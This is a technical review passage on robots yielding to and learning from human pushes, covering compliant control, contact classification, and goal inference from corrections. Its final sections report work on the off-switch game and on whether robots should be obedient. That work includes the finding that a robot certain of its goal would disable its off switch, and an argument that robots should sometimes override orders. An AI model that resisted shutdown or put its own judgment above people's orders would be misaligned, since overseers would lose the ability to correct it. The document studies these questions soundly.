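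A controller can enforce the equation in two ways. Under impedance control, it measures the hand's motion and commands a force, as the arm with the coffee mug does. Under admittance control, it measures or estimates the outside force, calculates how far the hand should give way, and moves the target by that amount. A stiff position controller then follows the target. Using the cart's disturbance observer to shift the cart's target would be admittance control.

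Sensor errors limit both methods. Margolis and colleagues found that their humanoid could estimate forces to within about 4 N. At a stiffness of 40 N/m, an error of that size makes an admittance controller misplace the hand by 10 cm. With an impedance controller at 1,000 N/m, an error of 1 cm in the hand's measured position changes the force by 10 N. They used 40 and 1,000 N/m as the limits of their robot's stiffness range.

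Li and colleagues tested a simulated walking robot with and without an admittance controller (M = 4 kg, D = 30 N·s/m, K = 50 N/m). The admittance controller supplied targets to a second controller, which repeatedly simulates the effects of possible motor commands and applies the best one. At this stiffness, a sustained pull of 5 N should move the robot 10 cm, and 10 N should move it 20 cm. The robot moved 11.5 and 18.9 cm with admittance control, close to the predicted values, and 1.5 and 2.3 cm without it. However, under the 10 N pull it completed only half of its runs with admittance control, compared with three quarters without.

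After release, the hand returns to the planned position, because that position never changed. With these values, the same equation predicts that a 20 cm offset shrinks to about 3 cm after one second and to less than 3 mm after two.

### Training policies to behave like springs

Margolis and colleagues built SoftMimic to combine this kind of prescribed yielding with a learned policy. They argue that just adding a reward for yielding works badly, because a stiff policy already scores well and small changes to it tend to score worse. So before training, a program calculates how the whole body should move if a force pushed one hand away from its planned position by force/K. The policy receives the original motion and the commanded stiffness K, and earns reward for matching the displaced motion. It is not given the force, so it has to infer it from the robot's joint readings.

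When the hands of a simulated standing robot were pushed, SoftMimic's measured stiffness rose with the commanded stiffness across the tested range of 40 to 1,000 N/m. A comparison policy was trained under the same forces but rewarded only for following the original motion. Its stiffness stayed at about 550 N/m whatever the command, because it has no input for a stiffness command. That is stiff enough that a 20 N push moves the hand less than 4 cm, whereas a spring of 40 N/m would give way by half a metre. The comparison policy also shuffled its feet when pushed, and the measurement included this movement as yielding, so its posture was stiffer than the figure suggests.

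Margolis and colleagues did not report the stiffness of a tracking policy trained without forces. Their result therefore shows that a policy trained with many forces can still be stiff, but not that the forces made it stiffer.

In Li and colleagues' 224 scenarios, a released SoftMimic policy moved 21.7 cm under constant forces, further than CompliantBot, but completed only 91 percent of its runs. SoftMimic's accuracy without a push depends on the motion. In Margolis and colleagues' own tests, it followed a walk as closely as the stiff policy did, but its average position error in a dance was about 6 cm, compared with about 3 cm for the stiff policy.

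*GentleHumanoid* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) limits how hard a humanoid's arms push back. During training, a program calculates how imaginary 0.1 kg masses at the shoulders, elbows and hands would move if a spring and damper pulled each one towards the planned motion while simulated contacts pulled it elsewhere. The policy earns reward when the robot's body moves as the masses do. The program caps the force from the spring and damper at a value the user chooses, between 5 and 15 N, and the policy receives this cap as an input. Once a person's pull exceeds the cap, the arm should stop resisting any harder. Such an arm has little authority, like the cart whose motor could supply only 15 N, so a person can overpower it.

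Lu and colleagues compared GentleHumanoid with two ordinary motion trackers, one trained without outside forces and one trained with forces of up to 30 N on its hands. In simulation, they pulled on a robot that was hugging someone, as a person trying to get free would. The force at the robot's hand settled at around 10 N for GentleHumanoid, above 13 N for the force-trained tracker and above 20 N for the tracker without force training. They then pulled on the wrist of a real G1 with a handheld force gauge. Here the force-trained tracker resisted most, with a peak force of 51.14 N, compared with 24.59 N for the other tracker. GentleHumanoid, with its force limit set to 10 N, kept the force between about 5 and 15 N.

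The ranking of the two trackers reversed between the simulated hug and the real robot. The hardware readings agree with Li and colleagues' finding, but the hand forces in the simulated hug contradict it. The tests used different postures, and one reported settled forces while the other reported peaks. Either difference might explain the reversal. Lu and colleagues also report only one peak for each tracker, which is weak evidence for a general effect.

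Chen and colleagues' tests of CHIP, a humanoid policy they trained by showing it false targets, provide indirect support. When two robots tried to lift an object together, those trained to resist forces did worse than those without force training because they pressed on the object too hard. But Chen and colleagues counted successful lifts and did not measure how far a steady pull moved either kind of robot.

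CHIP's own policy takes the desired amount of yielding as an input, so a person can intervene during a task by changing this setting. An operator controlling the robot through a virtual-reality headset made its hands stiff to open a spring-loaded door and soft to wipe a whiteboard. When a box got heavier, the operator raised the stiffness from 20 to 50 N/m.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CEER2*, used outside forces to produce a stiff policy. They pulled on a simulated humanoid with forces of up to 30 N during training, left its planned motion unchanged, and obtained a median stiffness of 621 N/m at the hands. They wanted a stiff policy because they would then train additional networks to soften its response by moving its targets. Stronger forces did not reliably make the policy stiffer. With training forces of up to 60 N, the median stiffness fell to about 407 N/m and the hands followed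 their commands less accurately.

### After the person lets go

Li and colleagues kept their policies fixed during the tests, so no policy could learn from a pull. All three policies returned to the planned motion almost exactly. CompliantBot moved the furthest during the pull and had the smallest added error afterwards, about a fifth of a millimetre.

Li and colleagues' walkers, like Spoljaric and colleagues' robot, follow a commanded velocity rather than a path, so a pull can still have a lasting effect on where they walk. Li and colleagues judged recovery by forward speed, so a walker pulled 39 cm to the left can count as fully recovered while walking along a new line.

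Luo and colleagues make use of this in a mode that lets the whole robot follow a pull:

target velocity = commanded velocity + force/B

With the damping B set to 60 N·s/m, a 30 N pull adds 0.5 m/s while it lasts. Across simulated pulls of 5 to 30 N, the robot moved 1.78 m on average in this mode, compared with 0.31 m in a mode trained to resist. When the pull ends, the formula returns the robot to its commanded velocity but not to its starting position.

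Chen and colleagues describe a similar rule for the hands, which moves the target itself:

new target = α × actual position + (1 − α) × old target

α lies between 0 and 1. If α were 0.1 and someone held the robot's hand 10 cm from its target, the target would move to within 1 cm of the hand in 22 steps. The hand would then stay near its new position when released. The robot would be changing its reference as well as yielding, but a snagged cable would move the target just as effectively. Unlike Losey and colleagues' arm, the rule does not infer what the person wants.

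### From laboratory pulls to stopping a robot

Most of these numbers come from simulation, including all of Li and colleagues' displacements and Margolis and colleagues' stiffness measurements. Lu and colleagues' gauge readings and three readings by Luo and colleagues come from real robots. Luo and colleagues needed 10.9, 17.2 and 28.0 N to pull a robot's hand about 5 cm at commanded stiffnesses of 100, 200 and 600 N/m. These forces correspond to actual stiffnesses of about 215, 339 and 551 N/m, so at its softest setting the robot was more than twice as stiff as commanded. They caution that manual measurements are only approximate.

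Li and colleagues also demonstrated CompliantBot on a real G1 but did not report the forces. A modest pull on the wrist made the walking robot raise its arm towards the person, and a stronger one made it step sideways too. A sufficiently strong pull stopped it from moving forward, though the command to walk remained active and it continued to step in place. Versions with a higher target force needed a stronger pull before they stopped advancing.

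The simulated pulls poorly imitate someone trying to stop a robot. In the main tests they lasted two or three seconds and ended on schedule whatever the robot did. The constant forces didn't grow when the robot resisted, whereas a person whose first pull fails will usually pull harder. The spring tests are more like a person who stands still and holds on, because the force rises as the robot moves away. In Lu and colleagues' simulated hug, the force represents a person with a reason to interrupt the robot.

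The measures of success are also based on the assumption that the robot should carry on. Li and colleagues pulled on walking robots with forces of 50 and 70 N for two seconds, and CompliantBot completed its task more often than the other policies at both strengths. Completing the task is a good result for a robot that brushes against furniture, but if the person pulling wanted the robot to stop, the test would record a failure as a success.

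A stiff robot doesn't always withstand a person's pull, either. In one simulated dance, a spring held the wrist of a robot running the ordinary policy. The robot resisted, the force rose and it fell over. CompliantBot gave way and kept dancing. Do and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulation with a 70 kg humanoid. A stiff motion tracker succeeded in 59 of 100 trials with outside forces, while their yielding policy succeeded in 98. A person may be able to stop a stiff robot only by pulling it over, and it could fall on them.

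Yielding also has risks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their policies have no explicit information about nearby obstacles or the purpose of an interaction. Without this information, CompliantBot might follow a strap caught in a lift door as readily as a hand guiding it away from the stairs.

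## Separating intended from unintended inputs by their signal

A strap caught in a lift door may pull as hard as a guiding hand, but seldom in quite the same way. Engineers of collaborative robots, which work within reach of people, try to use such differences so that the robot gives way to a guiding hand but stops or backs off after a collision. If a robot could reliably tell intended from unintended inputs, it could keep rejecting disturbances and still accept corrections.

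### Estimating the outside force

The cart's disturbance observer needs the cart's acceleration, which is hard to measure cleanly. Many robot arms avoid this by tracking momentum, which for the cart is 10 × velocity. Starting from rest, the controller adds up over time the forces it knows about (motor force and friction) and compares the total with the momentum the cart actually has. Any difference must come from outside:

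estimated push = K × [10 × velocity − sum over time of (motor force − 20 × velocity + estimated push)]

The estimate also appears on the right-hand side, which keeps it from growing without limit. It changes at a rate of K × (actual push − estimated push), so it approaches the actual push, and a larger K makes it do so faster. *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (Lippi, Gillini and colleagues, 2021) used this method on a seven-joint arm with K set to 50 per second. With this K, an estimate reaches 63 percent of the force of a sudden push within 20 ms and 95 percent within 60 ms.

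The estimate for an arm consists of one torque per joint. Lecture slides from the Technical University of Munich also describe using these torques to locate the contact. For example, a push on the forearm turns the shoulder and elbow but not the wrist. Converting the torques into a force requires a more exact contact point, which Lippi and colleagues obtained from a depth camera that tracked the person's body. A force that turns no joint, such as a push along a fully stretched arm straight towards the shoulder, leaves the estimate at zero.

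The estimate also includes forces from the robot's own task, such as the pressure of a sponge on a table. Lippi and colleagues recorded five rounds of wiping with nobody touching the arm, fitted a statistical model of the usual force, and subtracted that force from the estimate. They attribute the remainder to a person, so a dried lump of food that wasn't in the recordings could be mistaken for a human touch.

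### Sharp impacts and slow guidance

A guiding hand builds up its force gradually, whereas an impact arrives within milliseconds. Kouris, Dimeas and Aspragathos (2018) used this difference to sort contacts. *Actuator-level motion and contact episode learning and classification using adaptive resonance theory* (Bargsten and Kirchner, 2023) describes the 2018 method as splitting the measured force into frequencies and reporting a collision if the high frequencies are strong enough.

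If one 20 N push builds up evenly over half a second and another over 5 ms, the slow push has at most about 6 percent of the fast one's amplitude at every frequency between 10 and 100 Hz. An amplitude threshold in that band can easily separate them.

Classifying contacts by frequency can be very fast. Salt Ducaju, Olofsson and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Contact Detection and Classification for Kinesthetic Teaching in Robots*, report that earlier frequency methods classified contacts in a single direction in under 10 ms, while one machine-learning method needed at least 160 ms. But *Variable Admittance Control Based on Human-Robot Collaboration Observer Using Frequency Analysis* (2021) argues that the usual frequency calculation needs too long a stretch of data, and proposes a filter that updates with each new sample. Both claims can be true, because an impact shows up within a few samples,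 but a program needs a longer stretch of data to establish that a gentle push is slow.

The 10 ms result came from a separate force sensor mounted behind a handle. Salt Ducaju and colleagues tried the same analysis on a robot arm that was lowering a peg into a hole. The arm behaved like a soft spring and had only built-in joint sensors. The high-frequency part of the vertical force rose sharply when the peg hit an obstacle, but it also rose when a person later took hold of the arm to help. The researchers therefore used frequency to detect a contact and direction to classify it. A stationary obstacle can only push against the robot's movement, so a force in the direction of movement must come from a person. If the force opposes the movement and lies close to its line, their program reports a collision. Otherwise, it reports human guidance.

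This rule misclassifies one of the most important corrections. A person who wants to stop the arm may hold a hand in its path, and her hand then pushes back along the line of movement, as an obstacle would. The error matters less if the robot reacts gently to collisions. TUM's slides list four possible reactions: stopping, letting the arm float freely, moving quickly in the direction of the force, and slowing down or reversing along the planned path. Any of these would give her roughly what she wants.

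Sorting inputs by frequency also conflicts with integral action, which cancels the same steady and slow pushes that a frequency classifier attributes to people. A robot that uses both must switch off the integral term or move its target once it detects guidance. Otherwise, it will cancel the person's corrections.

### Learned classifiers

Lippi and colleagues trained two recurrent networks, which process measurements in sequence and keep a memory of earlier ones, instead of choosing a threshold by hand. One network detects whether a person is touching the arm, and the other classifies the contact as intended or accidental. Both receive only the size of the estimated force or torque, not its direction.

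The second network was trained on just over five minutes of data from one person, half of it accidental contact. Real accidents can't be scheduled for a recording session, so these contacts were presumably staged, in which case the network learned how a person imitates an accident.

In tests with the same person, the second network correctly classified 89.3 percent of samples, each a fiftieth of a second long. With four new people, accuracy fell to 81.6 percent. The network misclassified accidental contacts more often than intended ones. If the rows of the results table hold the true labels, it mistook 34 percent of the new people's accidental samples for intended ones and 11 percent of their intended samples for accidental ones. If the columns hold them, those rates are 27 and 15 percent.

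The robot has three reactions:

- If a person deliberately pushes its hand, the arm behaves like a 5 kg mass moving through thick fluid. A steady 20 N moves it at 0.2 m/s, and it resumes its task afterwards.
- If a person deliberately pushes another part of the arm, the elbow gives way while the hand stays on task.
- After an accidental contact, the arm retreats until it is about 40 cm from the person.

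During table wiping, the networks recognised a guiding hand in less than a second. Lippi and colleagues attribute the errors shown in their figures to the samples the networks need at the start of each contact, and say the errors did not disturb the collaboration in their demonstrations. The demonstrations they describe contain three intended contacts and one accidental one. These show that the system can work, but they are too few to estimate how often it fails. Even when the networks correctly recognise a correction, the arm only yields.

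Many corrections are brief. In *TATIC* (2026), a more recent system for a seven-joint arm, contacts in the 500 recorded episodes lasted between 0.53 and 1.98 seconds. TATIC goes beyond sorting contacts into intended and accidental by distinguishing requests to guide the arm, slow it, make it yield or switch its target. Its results suggest that much of the information in a push lies in how it changes over time. TATIC's estimates of the direction in which a person wanted to guide the arm had an average cosine of 0.891 with the correct direction (an error of roughly 27 degrees), compared with 0.641 (roughly 50 degrees) for a neural network that ignored changes over time.

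*A Distributed Multi-Modal Sensing Approach for Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tests a system that combines touch and motion sensors. The system achieved an F1-score, which penalises both missed and false detections, of 95.6 percent on recorded data. In live use with a moving robot, however, its median reaction time was 3.54 seconds, including the time people took to react and reach the robot. It did worse on pulling, squeezing and pushing, which are natural ways to correct a machine. It could still detect the start of a touch quickly, and the paper suggests using this to trigger an immediate safety reaction while classification continues in parallel. A robot could, for example, pause before the touch has been classified.

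Knowing which part of a person touched the robot also helps, since a touch from a palm is more likely to be deliberate than one from a hip. In *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots*, Kim (2017) combined contact sensing with a laser scanner on a mobile robot to recognise which body parts were touching it, and used certain contact gestures as commands.

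### Emergency shoves and steady wind

A classifier that separates guidance from accidents by signal frequency is least likely to recognise a correction when the correction is most urgent, because the person has no time to push gradually. For example, a nurse who sees a robot arm about to hit a patient will knock the arm aside. The force rises within a few hundredths of a second, so the classifier reports a collision. If the robot then retreats from the nurse, it may move back towards the patient.

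A steady wind causes the opposite error. Suppose an arm outdoors is holding a panel and the wind presses on it with 10 N. Because the force is steady, a frequency-based classifier would treat it as guidance. With Lippi and colleagues' settings for an intended push, the arm would drift at 10 cm per second. A shopping bag hung on the arm could make it drift downwards, and so could a person leaning on it while talking to a colleague. A camera would correctly detect the person's contact, but the person doesn't want the arm to move.

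More varied training data would help with some of these cases. For example, a hanging bag always pulls straight down, while a guiding hand usually changes direction. People can also adapt to the robot. A hospital could teach staff to tap an arm twice before guiding it, and accidental contact would rarely produce that pattern. But few people remember a code in an emergency, which is one reason to fit a separate stop switch.

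Bargsten and Kirchner observe that research on contact detection largely ignores the release of contact. But a correction often takes effect, or fails to, only after the person lets go.

### When corrections are rare

Even a classifier that handles typical contacts well can be wrong most of the times it reports a correction. Imagine a delivery robot in a hospital corridor that people and objects touch 1,000 times a month. Only 20 of these contacts are corrections, and the other 980 are accidental. A classifier that is right 90 percent of the time about both kinds recognises 18 of the 20 corrections. It also takes 98 accidental contacts for corrections, so the share of genuine corrections among those it obeys is

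18 / (18 + 98) = 16 percent

Suppose a designer raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, so that the robot responds to only 1 percent of accidental contacts but also misses half of the corrections.

| Classifier | Corrections obeyed (of 20) | Accidental contacts obeyed (of 980) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90 percent of the time about both | 18 | 98 | 90% |
| Higher threshold | 10 | 10 | 98% |
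| Calls every contact accidental | 0 | 0 | 98% |

The stricter classifier is 98 percent accurate but ignores half of the corrections. A classifier that ignores all of them is just as accurate, so overall accuracy is almost useless for judging how a robot treats rare corrections.

At the error rates Lippi and colleagues measured on new people, only 5 or 6 percent of the contacts the robot obeyed would be corrections. This estimate is probably too low, because the rates apply to single samples and a robot could wait for several before deciding. Their training data also contained equal amounts of intended and accidental contact, which suits a robot that people guide often. A designer who knows the real proportion can adjust the threshold to match, but that proportion may differ between a quiet ward and a crowded entrance.

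The best threshold also depends on how the robot responds to a detected correction. If it pauses for two seconds, 98 false alarms a month add only about three pauses a day, which is acceptable for catching 18 corrections. The same 98 errors would make the robot useless if each one permanently changed its route.

### One hand carrying both signals

The contacts discussed so far were either intended or accidental, but a person's hand can apply both kinds of input at once. When an operator uses a joystick in a moving vehicle, the vehicle's acceleration makes her torso and arm lag behind, and her hand pushes the stick unintentionally. Engineers call this biodynamic feedthrough. If the stick controls the vehicle, the unintended push causes more movement, which shakes her hand again. Biodynamic feedthrough occurs in excavators, powered wheelchairs and fighter jets.

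Here a disturbance enters through the reference, the channel for commands, whereas in the mug arm example a person's wish enters through the channel for disturbances.

Frequency only partly separates intended from unintended inputs. Deliberate tracking movements seldom exceed about 1 Hz, and feedthrough in one participant of the experiment below peaked at 2.5 and 5.5 Hz. But slower vehicle movements also shake the hand, and a filter or stiffer stick that suppresses this shaking also suppresses the operator's commands at the same frequencies. Sövényi and Gillespie, in *Cancellation of Biodynamic Feedthrough in Vehicle Control Tasks*, note that an earlier adaptive filter depended on intended and unintended movements having separate frequencies.

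Their own method measures the cause of the disturbance. Twelve people took part, each strapped into a seat on a platform that moved from side to side. The procedure had two stages:

1. The researchers locked the joystick with a peg, told the participant to hold it without trying to do anything, and shook the platform for two minutes. Nearly all the force on the stick now came from the shaking. From these recordings, they fitted a formula with nine coefficients that predicts the unintended force from recent accelerations.
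2. The participant used the unlocked joystick to steer the platform so that a cursor on a screen followed a moving target. In half of the trials, a motor on the joystick applied the predicted force in the opposite direction.

The platform responded with a delay of 0.2 seconds, as real vehicles may, and shook harder for four seconds out of every 20. In pilot tests without the cancellation controller, people avoided oscillations by following only the target's slow movements. They gave up following its faster movements because the machine couldn't separate those inputs from the shaking.

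The controller reduced the energy of the joystick's oscillations between 1 and 7 Hz by 75 percent. Between bursts, it cut the average tracking error by 44 percent, from about 37 to 20 mm. During bursts, the error fell only from 97 to 82 mm. In a companion experiment, reported in *Model-Based Cancellation of Biodynamic Feedthrough Using a Force-Reflecting Joystick*, Gillespie and Sövényi had twelve people steer only a cursor while the platform shook. The tracking error was 4.04 on a still platform, 9.62 on a moving one and 7.01 on a moving one with cancellation, so the controller removed just under half of the error that the motion added.

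The method does not depend on knowing what the operator intends. The motor's force depends on the measured acceleration, so it does not directly oppose a deliberate movement, even one at the same frequency as the shaking. The method requires an accelerometer on the vehicle and, at present, a separate formula for each person. Sövényi and Gillespie have anecdotal evidence that one person's controller may not suit another, and list posture, grip and clothing among the possible reasons. The method also removes only disturbances from the vehicle's motion, so if a passenger jogged the operator's elbow, the push would go through as a command.

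### Using one tug in two ways

A robot can sometimes treat the same force as both a disturbance and a correction. When a handler tugs on the robot guide dog of DeFazio and colleagues (2023), its legs counteract the tug to keep the robot balanced, while its navigation uses the tug's estimated direction as a command to change its target.

This solves the conflict between stability and obedience, but not the problem of identifying what caused a pull. If the lead caught on a door handle, the robot might treat that pull as a direction too. A guide dog's lead makes this mistake less likely because the person holding it causes most of the pulls, but designers cannot rely on this for a robot that anyone can touch anywhere.

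The force alone can show how hard and how suddenly something pushed, and often where. A classifier infers intention from how people and objects usually push, so it fails when an intended and an unintended push produce the same measurements. Distinguishing them requires further information, such as the vehicle's acceleration or a camera image. Even then, identifying a push on the mug arm as intended does not establish whether the person wants the mug lower, moved more slowly or somewhere else.

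## Treating a correction as evidence about the goal

Losey and colleagues treat the objective of the person pushing the mug arm as a quantity known to her but hidden from the robot. Each push is an observation the robot can use to estimate that objective.

### From a push to a new plan

Their model scores each moment of a task with a reward:

reward = θ · φ − λ × (size of push)²

The features φ are numbers between 0 and 1, each measuring one aspect of the task, such as how close the mug is to the table. The weights θ represent how much the person cares about each feature, and the dot product multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. The last term subtracts the person's effort, multiplied by the positive constant λ, because she would rather not push. The robot knows the features but has only an estimate of the weights.

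The robot also needs a rule that connects pushes to weights. Losey and colleagues assume that the probability of a push is proportional to e^Q, where Q is the total reward under the person's weights if the robot behaves ideally after the push. Clumsy pushes are therefore less likely but still possible.

An exact calculation with this rule would take far too long for an arm that has to respond while somebody is holding it. The robot uses a shortcut instead:

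1. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push, keeping both ends fixed, and treats the bent path as the one the person intended.
2. It adds up each feature along the intended path and along the planned path, and changes its weights by the difference:

   new θ = old θ + α × (features of intended path − features of planned path)

3. It plans the best path under the new weights, and an impedance controller follows that path.

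The constant α sets how much the robot learns from one push. Suppose α is 0.1 and closeness to the table totals 3 on the planned path and 5 on the intended one. The weight on closeness then rises by 0.2, and the robot carries the mug lower for the rest of the way. It would also carry the mug lower over a second table that nobody had pushed it towards.

A simpler method bends the path in response to each correction but learns no weights. Losey and colleagues simulated both methods with a robot that carried coffee over a laptop. Each bend changed only the nearby part of the path, so the simulated person had to keep correcting the robot. The robot that learned weights avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections.

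The arm's impedance controller still resists a push. The researchers kept this resistance so that the person can feel the robot's planned path and tell whether she needs to push again.

### People teaching a real arm

Ten people with technical backgrounds tested the method on a seven-joint arm that carried a cup. The arm started each of three tasks with a wrong objective, which made it tilt the cup, carry it too high above the table or move it over a laptop. The researchers chose the right objective, showed participants the path it produced, and asked them to correct the arm with as little interaction as possible. Each participant did every task twice with the learning arm and twice with an arm that had the same impedance controller but never changed its weights.

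With the learning arm, people used less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm's path came closer to the one they had been shown. Each difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.0001). Participants also rated both arms on seven-point scales, on which higher is better:

| Rating | Impedance only | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
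| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Responses were easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Responses were not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The first three differences are large. The differences in the last two rows, which concern predictability, are not statistically significant. One participant said that a hard enough push sometimes seemed to put the robot into another mode. After one or two pushes, a person can learn how a spring will respond, but an arm that replans may do something new each time. With ten participants, though, the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

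The conditions favoured learning because each task had only one unknown weight, the designers had supplied exactly the feature that participants needed to change, and every push was deliberate. The update rule has no test for accidents, so the robot would also have learned from someone stumbling against the arm.

### Which parts of a push to learn from

Even a deliberate push can change the wrong weight. Someone who presses the cup towards the table may also tilt it unintentionally, and the update rule then changes the weight on keeping the cup upright. Losey and colleagues proposed a second version of the rule that changes only one weight per push, the one whose feature changed most.

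Twelve people compared the two versions on one task where only the cup's height was wrong and another where both its height and its angle were wrong. When both were wrong, changing one weight at a time produced weights clearly closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, the one-at-a-time arm kept the cup more upright, but its final path was further from the right height. Some pushes may have tilted the cup more than they lowered it, in which case the arm would have adjusted the weight for angle instead of the one for height.

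In both tasks, the one-at-a-time arm made fewer changes in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what it had learned. There was no significant difference in how hard or how long they pushed.

Both versions treat each push as a separate event, which fails when people correct a robot in stages. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which two robot arms carried a bag of groceries towards the wrong side of a table. Participants could push only one arm at a time, so to redirect the bag they had to stretch or squeeze it with the first push and restore its shape with the second. A robot that considers only the first push infers that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

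Their method scores the whole series of pushes. For each candidate set of weights, it adds up the reward of the path after every push, counts earlier pushes for less, and subtracts the person's effort. Nine people took part, and the robots had to identify the right weights among three candidates:

| What the robots learned from | Right weights identified |
|---|---|
| Each push separately | 31% |
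| The final path only | 53% |
| The whole sequence | 82% |

Learning from each push separately was no better than guessing, which would have been right a third of the time. Results varied widely between participants, but the gap between 31 and 82 percent is large. In an online version with 15 people and a single simulated robot, the final path was about as informative as the whole sequence, because one robot is easy to correct completely.

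The timing of a correction also carries information, because the person had let the robot continue until then. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, found that timing helped a robot infer a person's goal from the first moments of a correction but added little to precise estimates. They also cite their earlier finding that people intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot looks more competent. A push on a robot that looks competent may therefore be weaker evidence of a mistake.

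Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, assumes only that the corrected movement is better than the one it replaced, and that the robot's behaviour was getting worse shortly before the person stepped in. This drops the assumption that a correction is close to ideal. On 876 corrections from 120 people, combining the two assumptions worked well for inferring goals and predicting corrections, including for people whose data was not used in training.

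### How a prior limits what a push can teach

All these methods require the robot to have some doubt about its goal. Suppose it starts with a 10 percent probability that its goal is wrong, and a push is four times as likely if the goal is wrong as if it is right. By Bayes' rule, each push multiplies the odds:

odds that the goal is wrong, after a push = 4 × odds before it

The odds begin at 1 to 9. One push raises them to 4 to 9, or 31 percent, and a second raises them to 16 to 9, or 64 percent. Other starting points give very different results:

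| Starting probability that the goal is wrong | After one push | After two pushes | Pushes needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 64% | 2 |
| 1% | 4% | 14% | 4 |
| One in a million | 4 in a million | 16 in a million | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

If each push multiplies the odds that the robot has the wrong goal by four, ten pushes are enough to change the belief of even an extremely confident robot. If the robot is certain of its goal, those odds start at zero and stay there however often it is pushed. It may still give way to a push physically, or obey a stop switch that works independently of its goal, but it can only treat the push as a disturbance, not as evidence about the goal.

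The factor of four also depends on how often people and objects touch the robot by accident. Suppose that in any minute there is a 4 percent chance that someone deliberately pushes the robot if its goal is wrong, a 1 percent chance if its goal is right, and a 10 percent chance that something bumps into it either way. Ignoring overlaps, a contact is then only 14/11, or about 1.3, times as likely if the goal is wrong, and one contact raises the probability that the goal is wrong from 10 to 12 percent. A contact classifier that filtered out nine in ten bumps but no corrections would raise the factor to 2.5. The robot can let an ambiguous push change its estimate less than a clear one, without having to decide whether the push was intended.

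Multiplying by four for each push is correct only if the pushes are independent. Someone who pushes again because the first push did nothing is partly repeating herself, so two pushes may be weaker evidence than the figure in the table.

Designers can accidentally give a goal zero probability by leaving out a feature. A robot with no feature for the laptop, for example, gives zero probability to every goal that involves avoiding it. Losey and colleagues assume that the robot has all the features it needs. Wang and colleagues describe a safeguard by Bobu and colleagues, which gives a correction less weight if none of the robot's current hypotheses explains it well. This prevents the robot from learning something false, but the robot then largely ignores a person whose wish it cannot represent.

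### The off-switch game

If a push is evidence about the goal, a robot has a reason to let people intervene. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse this with a simple game. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. She knows U and the robot does not, but its objective is to maximise her value. It has three options:

- Act at once, which is worth U.
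- Announce the action and wait. If she allows it, the result is worth U. If she switches the robot off, the result is worth 0.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot thinks an action has an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If she always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because she stops the action whenever it would do harm. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person is perfectly rational, and strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

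The result depends on the robot's model of the person. If the robot expects her to press the switch half the time, whatever the action is worth, then waiting is worth 2, half as much as acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a press to lightning, and show that a robot that treats the person as an ordinary part of its environment never strictly prefers to wait. An ordinary Markov decision process treats people this way.

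Real people are less random than lightning but do make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting in the example is worth 8 − 12e, which beats acting only if e is below one third. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it tolerates:

| Robot's probability that the action is harmful | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless person | Error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
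|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot's best guess)

Here s measures how strongly the person's chance of allowing an action rises with its value. If she pressed at random, s would be zero, leaving only the second term, the loss the robot would expect from lightning. The formula multiplies doubt about the goal by trust in the person, so waiting cannot benefit the robot if either is zero.

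People sometimes want low tolerance for mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem (2026)* similarly defines the problem relative to circumstances, because the desirable response to a shutdown request may depend on the situation.

A designer also cannot make a robot safe by making it as uncertain as possible about the goal. A robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants wastes information it has, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this waste grew when the robot had more actions to choose from.

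Later work extended the game beyond these simple assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game (2017)* shows that for any belief and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game (2025)* confirms, for several models of imperfect human reasoning, that a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game (2024)* criticizes the original game for leaving out private information, since the machines of most concern may well know things that people don't. A person who hasn't seen what the robot has seen may stop a good action, which counts as an error in the table.

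### The cost of obedience

*AGI Safety Literature Review (2018)* describes a debate over whether it is a feature or a bug when a robot weighs its orders instead of simply following them.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that disobedience can be useful. In their model, a robot infers a person's preferences from all the orders she has given so far, then chooses the action that best fits them, even if she has just ordered a different one. If she sometimes errs, a robot with an accurate model of her earns her more reward than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying. In simulations, the robot's obedience fell over time until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

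Milli and colleagues also tested robots with inaccurate models. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it should have, but still outperformed blind obedience. A robot whose model lacked a relevant feature obeyed too little and could do worse than if it had always obeyed. They therefore recommend erring toward a more complex model.

Missing features make a robot disobedient. Suppose a robot can hold a mug low, halfway up or high, and its only feature is height. A positive weight on height makes high the best choice, and a negative weight makes low the best. Halfway is never the single best choice, whatever the weight, so an order to hold the mug halfway up looks to the robot like a mistake, however often the person repeats it.

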